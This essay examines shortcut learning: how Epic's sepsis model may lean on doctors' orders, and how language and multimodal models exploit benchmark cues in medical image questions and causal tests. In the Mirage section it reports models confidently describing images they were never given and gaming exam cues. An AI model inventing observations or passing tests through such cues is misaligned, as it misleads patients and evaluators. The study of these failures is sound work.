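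One kind of medical shortcut could work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" already show the tube. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network might learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients. Something similar may have happened with sepsis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning before it develops. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record, such as test results and medications. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when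 the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, which was not one of the three, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

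Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, including only 843 of the septic ones. It therefore missed 67% of the cases, and about 12% of its alerts were correct. The alerts also gave doctors little new information, since only 183 of the septic patients, or 7%, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

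### Different definitions and different patients

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and less useful to hospitals and patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the Michigan study.

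A sepsis model's measured performance can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of Epic's later version 2 with three standard definitions, using 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The patients and scores were the same each time, but the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on the definition. That spread of 0.09 is nearly half the gap between 0.83, the top of Epic's reported range for version 1, and Michigan's 0.63. Dutta and colleagues also cite a test of version 1 by Cull and colleagues that relied on diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83.

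A study of nine hospitals in one network found that version 1 of the Epic sepsis model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (summarised by the University of Michigan in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the hospital with the lowest rate, 4%. A model without any shortcut might show the same pattern, because very sick patients often have failing organs and abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis.

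### Alerts that followed the doctor

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for a shortcut more directly. Using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, they calculated version 1's AUROC several times, each time discarding the scores that came after a particular event. For comparison, they built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, leaving out everything clinicians had ordered.

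| Scores counted | Epic version 1 | Model without clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first blood culture order | 0.53 | |
| Before any sign of testing or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The 0.87 figure has no practical value, because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The 0.62 figure agrees with the earlier Michigan study. But in 85% of septic stays, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Without the scores that came after such orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

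Doctors often order a blood culture because they suspect a serious infection. Of the four kinds of order that Kamran and colleagues examined, the timing of blood cultures mattered most, while discarding the scores that followed an order for intravenous fluids hardly changed the result. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Much of Version 1's apparent skill probably came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers say only that they suspect this.

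Another reason for the drop is that the record contains less information early in a stay. It held a median of 22 clinical orders before the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. With the earlier cut-off, the simple model, which used no orders, lost 0.09, while Epic's model lost 0.15. As a rough estimate, the earlier cut-off may therefore explain more than half of the drop, and version 1's reliance on what clinicians did may explain the rest. This evidence is weaker than that from the X-ray experiments because nobody added a blood culture to a record, or removed one, to see whether the score changed.

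If the explanation is right, a blood culture order works like the low barometer needle. The order is evidence of sepsis, but ordering cultures for every patient would not cause it. Unlike a hospital's metal tokens, the cue predicts the disease at every hospital, so testing the model at a new site may not reveal that it relies on the cue. The cue doesn't help before a doctor has suspected anything, which is when the hospital most needs the model.

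Evidence from Houston fits this account. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. In half of the septic visits with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis by six hours or less. Other causes are possible here too, because the study defined sepsis differently than Epic did when developing version 1, and its patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, probably differed from those in Epic's data.

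Patel and colleagues combined the external tests of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. The estimate covers 11 sites and more than 900,000 stays, but the evidence is less varied than those totals suggest because nine of the sites belong to one hospital network. The other two entries are studies of a single hospital over overlapping periods, one by Wong, Otles and colleagues and the other by Kamran and colleagues.

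In the same review, Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, performed almost as well as Epic had reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The AUROCs of its models for readmission, end-of-life care and missed appointments were 0.03 to 0.15 lower than Epic had reported.

### Version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, some months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Version 2 replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by those before it. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection.

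The largest change in practice may be local tuning. A hospital can retrain version 2 on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits. Tuning removes part of the problem of moving a model to a new site, because the model is then trained on that site's patients. It would not remove a shortcut that also works in the hospital's past records, such as relying on a doctor's order.

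In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 visits to four health systems that had tuned and switched on version 2. The table shows the AUROC for whole visits, the AUROC for individual predictions about the next four hours, and the share of flagged visits in which the patient had sepsis. For the last column, the researchers set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the septic patients.

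| Health system | AUROC, per visit | AUROC, per prediction | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.86 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 20% |

Even after tuning, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a threshold that suits one hospital could fail at another. Between 74% and 87% of flagged visits were false alarms. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These were some of the hardest patients, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all septic patients.

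Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing its scores to staff. Under Sepsis-3, they found no drop in AUROC when they excluded scores produced after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first lactate order.

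Neither study could show that version 2 finds patients whom doctors would miss. Both teams applied Sepsis-3 by using orders for cultures or antibiotics to identify suspected infections. A septic patient whom nobody tested or treated was therefore classified as not having sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient counted as a false alarm.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A model that updates every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores for one patient, and researchers calculate an AUROC from them in two ways. Some calculate it per patient, comparing the highest score from each stay between patients who developed sepsis and those who didn't. For patients who developed sepsis, they count only the scores from before it began. Others calculate it per prediction, checking for each score whether sepsis followed within a fixed number of hours.

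A patient's highest score depends partly on how many scores the patient has. If scores were random, a patient with 40 would have a higher maximum than a patient with 20 two times out of three, because each of the 60 scores is equally likely to be the largest. Judging a model by each patient's highest score can therefore help or hurt it, depending on whether patients with or without sepsis have more scores. It may have hurt version 1 in the strictest test by Kamran and colleagues, where septic patients often had only a few hours of scores before the first order, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours.

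*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same data, from 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Version 2, without local tuning, had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The researchers also simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

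The 0.62 is much lower than the per-prediction figures in the four-system study. Lack of tuning may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model's AUROC did not benefit from higher scores in the first hours of a stay, when sepsis most often begins.

Michigan's 0.63 for version 1 and the range of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 are both per-patient figures, but they cover different groups of patients, so the difference between them does not measure how much the model improved. The version 1 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while the version 2 study included emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency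 department.

The four-system study offers the fairest comparison of the two versions because version 1 kept running in the background on the same visits. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 beat it at every site. Because version 1 reached 0.84 in one system, part of the apparent progress since 2021 must reflect different patients and a different definition. The hospitals had tuned only version 2, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the new design and how much from local data.

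### A sepsis model that transferred

Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model from Duke University, is evidence that correlational systems can work at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it in a community health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 (*Evaluating Sepsis Watch Generalizability through Multisite External Validation*, 2025). Wong, Currey and colleagues list it among the models with generally better reported performance than Epic's version 2.

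The definition of sepsis, the mix of patients and the scoring method can each change an AUROC by 0.1 or more, so these figures do not show that Sepsis Watch is the better product. A model could also score well at a new site by relying on doctors' orders, which are informative everywhere. Still, a model that learned from associations in one health system's records kept a high score in another, and its developers did not need a causal model to achieve this.

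### Effects on patients and continued use

Version 1 may have helped some patients despite its low accuracy scores. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, gave some of its emergency staff access to the alerts. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had the usual care. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes the trial as randomised, which makes it the strongest evidence on outcomes for either version. Pharmacists received the alerts as well as doctors, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention. Even an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could speed up treatment if it brings a second person to the bedside.

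Other results are mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider that study at serious risk of bias, partly because hospitals that look harder for sepsis also find milder cases.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared about four months of visible alerts in one health system with the period before. With the alerts, 1.21% of all inpatients died, a third fewer than the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted without them. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts could explain the whole difference only if they prevented nearly all of those deaths. Other changes in the hospital or its patients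 probably account for much of it. The four-system study of version 2 did not measure outcomes.

Hospitals have been slow to replace version 1. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

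## Do language and multimodal models still take shortcuts?

Recent language and multimodal models still take shortcuts, although the strongest ones depend much less on some of them. The hospital models learned one task from one kind of data, while large language models learn from a much wider range of text, and multimodal models also learn from images. That variety could weaken many spurious correlations, just as photographs from a second source would in the cow-and-camel example. Nearly all the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so it shows more about what the tests measure than about how products fail in use.

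### Judging two sentences by one of them

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could often choose the right label from the second sentence alone. The people paid to write the second sentences had left clues, such as negative words in contradictions. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that models also tended to predict implication when the two sentences shared most of their words. Such a model might predict that "The judge thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge".

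A model does not necessarily use every clue in the data. In MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested which clues classifiers rely on. A language model proposed surface patterns, then edited sentences to remove each pattern without changing how the two sentences were related. If the classifier's prediction shifted, it had been using the pattern. BERT, a text classifier from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested. Its successor RoBERTa relied on six and ignored clues to contradiction that BERT used. The same method found no reliance on any of the patterns in classifiers that judged whether a review was positive or negative.

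### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Language models that follow instructions can learn a subtler cue, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, such as adverb, verb, noun. If geography questions in the training data usually share one sequence, a model may treat that sequence as the sign of a geography question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answered "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

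To test this, they built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these examples and then varied the prompts. The table shows the accuracy of the largest version, with 13 billion parameters.

| Wording of the prompt | Usual sentence pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
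| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but borrowing another subject's pattern cut it by more than half. The smaller versions also lost 40 to 50 points. However, random words usually stopped the model from giving the expected answer, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

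The design of the experiment probably explains part of the drop. Shaib and colleagues worded every prompt neutrally, with phrases like "Paris is associated with", so that the words would not reveal the subject. That left the sentence pattern as one of the few clues to which fact should complete the prompt, so a model that used it was learning what it needed to fit the training data.

The evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at classifying tweets as positive or negative fell from 85% to 48% when Shaib and colleagues reworded the prompt with synonyms and used a pattern from another task. They also report signs of the shortcut in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. But Llama scored 33% under both conditions in the same comparison, and on a language-inference test it fell only from 84% to 81%. Llama's scores on the tweets are all simple fractions, such as two ninths and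 five sixths, which suggests there were very few test items.

### Medical questions without the image

Medical benchmarks often pair an image with a short case description and several possible answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six models on such questions. Removing the image lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. A detailed case description can legitimately point to the diagnosis, so these results alone do not show that the model took a shortcut.

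The researchers therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some had no text beyond a request for the diagnosis. The researchers also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. The table shows accuracy on both sets for five of the models. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | 175 questions, with image | Same questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | Same questions, swapped image |
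|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Without the images, GPT-5 scored as well as a test-taker who knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest at random. A score that high on 175 questions is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o scored below chance because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response when a necessary image is missing.

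Gu and colleagues then looked for the cue by replacing wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell with each replacement and reached 20% once all four wrong options had been replaced. Its success had therefore depended on the original options. The questions are public, so GPT-5 may have recognised them from its training data. The right answer may also have stood out among wrong options that an editor had written to go with it.

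Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 42.9%. "Unknown" would have been an honest answer, but GPT-5 apparently ruled it out. Guessing among four options instead of five raises the expected score from 20% to 25%, about as much as GPT-5 gained.

The evidence that models rely on the order of the answer options is less convincing. With the options shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without images but eight more with images. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of a shortcut and the gain as possibly random, although the two are nearly the same size.

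The image swap is the closest match to the experiments with exchanged backgrounds and X-ray markers, because it changes the image and leaves the text alone. If GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its original answers, it would have scored at most 17% after the swap. It scored 51.7%, so it used many of the new images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap may have made the questions harder, since some replacement images may show the disease less clearly. The accuracy figures don't separate errors in which a model kept its original answer, as it would if it relied on a shortcut, from errors in which it chose another wrong option.

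### Describing images that are not there

A model may also fail to mention that an image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images that were not supplied. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. When prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators often add, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases.

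Because of this behaviour, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could still receive an alarming diagnosis. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing scans and skin photographs, it reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

The study's best-known result is on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model on the benchmark's public training questions. The model cannot process images and has only 3 billion parameters, but on held-out questions it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points.

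Since this model cannot process X-rays, its score must come from patterns in the questions and answers. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed, but not that the leading multimodal models used the same patterns, because the small model had been trained on more than half a million questions from the same source. Like the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, it did well on an in-distribution test by using patterns that would not help a new patient.

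Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six other benchmarks and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by flipping a coin. For GPT-5 on the 175 questions in the Microsoft study, the ratio is 57%, but it falls to 38% after subtracting 20 points from both scores to account for guessing.

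GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when it was told the image was missing and invited to guess than when it was asked the question as if the image were there. Asadi and colleagues suggest that it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it isn't told the image is missing. Or it may just become more cautious when invited to guess. Either way, benchmark designers who look for flawed questions by asking models to guess will miss some of them.

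### Why training allows a model to ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour to the training objective in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They prove that the best possible model and the best model that ignores images differ in average loss by I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A given the question Q. If the answer is "yes" for 90% of questions asking whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the image can add at most 0.47 bits per question, compared with a full bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less training penalises a model for ignoring the image.

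Ordinary training data also pair each question with the right image, so training never covers what a model should do with a blank image or another patient's scan. The model then answers as if the expected image were present.

Ahmed and colleagues added such cases. They first taught models to match questions with images, then trained them to answer each question when it came with its own image and to decline when it came with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated one. Across ten open models, the share of invalid images that a model answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which a hospital system might easily supply by mistake.

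The training also made models refuse some questions that came with the right image. In four runs of the same training procedure on one model, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%, so a developer would have to check whether each trained copy refuses too often to be useful.

### Removing clues from the answer options

The studies described so far mostly remove or change images. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead removed clues from the answer options. Students know some of these clues from multiple-choice exams, such as the right answer being the longest or the wrong ones containing implausible words like "always" and "never".

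The researchers edited the options while keeping the medical content and the right answer the same. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version.

| Clue removed | Questions | Average change in accuracy | Change for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is the longest | 306 | −6.6 points | −1.8 points |
| Right answer stands out by location or similar wording | 101 | −4.8 points | −0.5 points |
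| Wrong answers contain absolute or conspicuous wording | 101 | −3.5 points | −1.4 points |

The researchers lengthened one or two wrong options to remove the length clue. Models then chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, models should have chosen all the wrong options more often. The longer wording may also have made those options more plausible, but a second experiment supports the role of length. Models saw only the options, and shortening the right answer made them choose it 6.8 points less often.

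GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in this comparison and depended least on these clues. Its confidence intervals for the effects of length and location include zero. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano lost 6.3 points when the length clue was removed. GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, which may have made the revised questions easier for it, but the results are still good evidence that more capable models rely less on such exam clues.

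### When selection produces a very low score

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also assembled a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Models scored only 5.2% on it without images, while open models averaged 54.0% without images across the six benchmarks in the wider study. The new set may therefore seem almost free of shortcuts.

But removing shortcuts can only lower accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is between 20% and 26% on the benchmarks that supplied the questions. The reported 5.2% is about a quarter of that. The most likely reason is the way the researchers selected questions. They kept 22.6% of the candidates, after scoring them for difficulty and dependence on the image. If they discarded questions that models had answered correctly without the image, they also discarded the models' lucky guesses. Models often repeat the same guess, so they would then do worse than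 chance on the remaining questions. Some models may also have declined to answer, as GPT-4o did in the Microsoft study.

Selection must therefore account for most of the gap between chance and 5.2%. It probably also explains much of the drop from the higher starting accuracy, since editing the options lowered accuracy by only a few points. The low score is a poor measure of how well the new set prevents shortcuts.

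A cleaning method proposed by Asadi and colleagues has the same problem. It discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% of the questions by chance alone. On a microscopy benchmark, the method removed 77%, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the cleaned sets are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

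Selecting questions for difficulty can also raise the share that are badly written. When medical experts reviewed 70 errors on the 1,000-question set, they attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data and 36 to failures to understand the image or reason about it. Models averaged only 26.6% even with images, and part of the difficulty must come from questions that no reader could answer reliably.

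### From benchmarks to products

A high score without images shows that a model can pass the benchmark without using the skill it is meant to test, but not that the model lacks that skill. GPT-5 scored 29 points higher on the 175 questions when it had the images, and a model can use an image when it has one while relying on other cues when it doesn't. Asadi and colleagues make the same point and don't claim that models never use images.

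These tests also differ from clinical use. A doctor seldom gives a model five options or a question that has been online for years, so models could not use some of these shortcuts in practice. That may lower their accuracy without producing the specific errors seen in the tests. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that leading models can score about 92 on medical exams, but that the best result on a benchmark built from real clinical text was 44.8%. Reliance on exam clues could explain the gap, but the clinical tasks may simply be harder. To find out whether a product fails because of a shortcut, researchers would need to study it in use, as they did with the sepsis models.

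Another objection to the Microsoft study is that the models it tested were already old when it reached a wide medical audience. Topol (2026), a cardiologist, announced in June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published a stress test of GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was probably a later version of the same study. OpenAI and Google had released newer models by then. The objection has some merit, because GPT-5.4 depended little on the clues that Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed.

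Newer models still have this problem. In the wider six-benchmark study, GPT-5.4 answered 61.6% of the questions without images, compared with 73.3% with them, although case histories explain some of the score without images. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes describe images they weren't given more often than older versions do. Even models from late 2026 relied somewhat on shortcuts in the tests of out-of-place objects.

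### Shortcuts that make wrong answers look certain

Developers could tolerate more shortcuts if they could detect the resulting errors. Many methods for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, look for signs that a model is uncertain, for example by measuring how much probability it gives its answer or checking whether it gives the same answer several times. These methods can fail when a strong spurious correlation makes the model confident in a wrong answer.

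Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using invented biographies of 20,000 people. They linked surnames to attributes such as birth city and varied the strength of the link. At a strength of 0.9, a surname determined the attribute for 90% of people, and the rest received a random value. As the link grew stronger, the detectors became worse at separating true answers from false ones. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also said it less often. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, had the same problem.

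The models' confidence was partly justified, because if surnames usually reveal a birth city, a guess based on the surname will usually be right. The detector fails on the exceptions, where the surname is as strong a basis for confidence as it is in ordinary cases. This is the cow-and-camel problem again, with the added difficulty that the model's stated confidence doesn't show which guesses are wrong.

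The strength of correlations in real training data isn't known, so Wang, Dong and colleagues estimated it by measuring how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 were more confident and more consistent. In two smaller open models, most detectors did little better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. These detectors need access to a model's internal calculations, so the researchers could not run them on GPT-5. Overlap may reflect other differences between questions, such as how well known their subjects are, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

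### Do high scores on causal tests show causal reasoning?

If language models could already reason reliably about interventions, developers might not need a separate causal system. Recent models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, which seems to support that possibility. Its software generates yes-or-no questions about causes and effects, each with some probabilities and a causal diagram described in words. Because it can produce new questions indefinitely, memorising old ones should not help.

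*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that the software also generates the same shortcuts indefinitely. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, then ask whether do(condition) would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities in the question almost always gives the right answer. Someone who did this with the barometer would conclude that pushing the needle down brings rain.

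A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using only surface features of the questions. Language models can also learn the patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues chose four open models that had probably not seen CLadder, and these scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. Copies of CLadder have circulated online since 2023, so newer models may have improved partly by learning its patterns.

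The researchers also removed the background and the causal diagram from the questions, which should make many of them impossible to answer. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is suggestive, but there is another possible explanation. Comparing the two probabilities is the correct method when no confounder connects a cause and its effect, so a model that assumed there was no confounder whenever the diagram was missing could still answer many questions correctly.

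Models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance on questions that were missing some or all of the probabilities needed to calculate the answer. Everyday knowledge of the subject might explain some of these answers, but the results when Clarke and colleagues deleted single words are harder to explain. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong nearly every time after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", although the word had no bearing on the calculation.

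Leading models also scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a causal benchmark with similar questions, where guessing gives about 50%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over. But the random forest trained on CLadder's surface features scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two benchmarks must share some shortcuts that the language models did not use. The near-chance scores may also depend on how the test was run, including how much the models could reason before answering.

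These experiments make CLadder scores poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they do not show that the models are incapable of it. A developer who wants a model to predict the effects of actions would learn more by comparing its predictions with the results of real experiments that were not in its training data.

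## Who pays when a shortcut fails?

The argument's second claim is that shortcut failures cost developers money. If a product's failures hurt only its users, the developer has little commercial reason to replace a shortcut with a robust rule, however serious the harm. The claim therefore depends on how often conditions change once a product is in use and how much of the resulting cost the developer bears.

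### When would a seller prefer the robust rule?

In the cow-and-camel example, the background rule is 95% accurate under familiar conditions and 10% accurate under shifted ones, while the shape rule is 90% accurate under both. If s is the share of uses under shifted conditions, the background rule's average accuracy is 0.95 − 0.85s. The shape rule is therefore more accurate overall once s exceeds about 5.9%.

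The threshold is this low only because the shortcut fails so badly under shifted conditions. The robust rule performs better overall when s exceeds a/(a + d), where a is the shortcut's advantage under familiar conditions and d is its disadvantage under shifted ones. Here a is 5 points and d is 80. If d were also 5 points, the robust rule would perform better only when more than half of all uses were shifted. About half of the radiology algorithms that Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed lost little or nothing at new hospitals, so small losses are realistic.

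The threshold depends on r, the cost to the seller of an error under shifted conditions divided by the cost of one under familiar conditions. Raising the cost of every error by the same factor doesn't change the threshold, because both rules' expected costs rise by that factor. The seller's expected cost is proportional to 0.05(1 − s) + 0.90rs for the background rule and 0.10(1 − s) + 0.10rs for the shape rule, so the shape rule is cheaper when s exceeds 1/(1 + 16r).

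| Seller's cost for an error under shifted conditions, relative to one under familiar conditions | Share of shifted uses above which the robust rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 0.6% |
| The same | 5.9% |
| One tenth | 38.5% |
| One hundredth | 86.2% |

The ratio could be high for a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar hazard, but it is probably low for many other products. Errors under familiar conditions tend to show up in demonstrations, when the customer can still decide not to buy, while errors under unfamiliar conditions may appear only after the customer has paid.

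If two rules cost the same to build, a seller who bears the same small share of every error's cost would still choose the more accurate one. The size of that share matters when the robust rule costs more. Suppose a product sorts 100,000 photographs, each error costs $100, and the robust version costs $50,000 more to build. If 10% of uses are shifted, the robust version prevents 3,500 errors, worth $350,000, so the seller profits from building it only by bearing more than a seventh of the cost of errors. A seller who bears the full cost should build it once more than 6.5% of uses are shifted. That threshold rises to 17.6% for a seller who bears 5% of the cost, and to 64.7% for one who bears 1%.

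### Can buyers see the fault?

Customers could discourage shortcuts by paying less for products that rely on them, but they would first have to detect the problem. A hospital can check for it by comparing a model's predictions with what happened to its own patients. In a survey that Nong and co-authors published in 2025, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, such as lower accuracy for some groups of patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* adds that 79% of the hospitals with models used ones from the company that supplied their record software.

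ONC, the US government's health technology office, has since published figures for 2024 that separate hospitals testing most of their models from those testing only a few.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |

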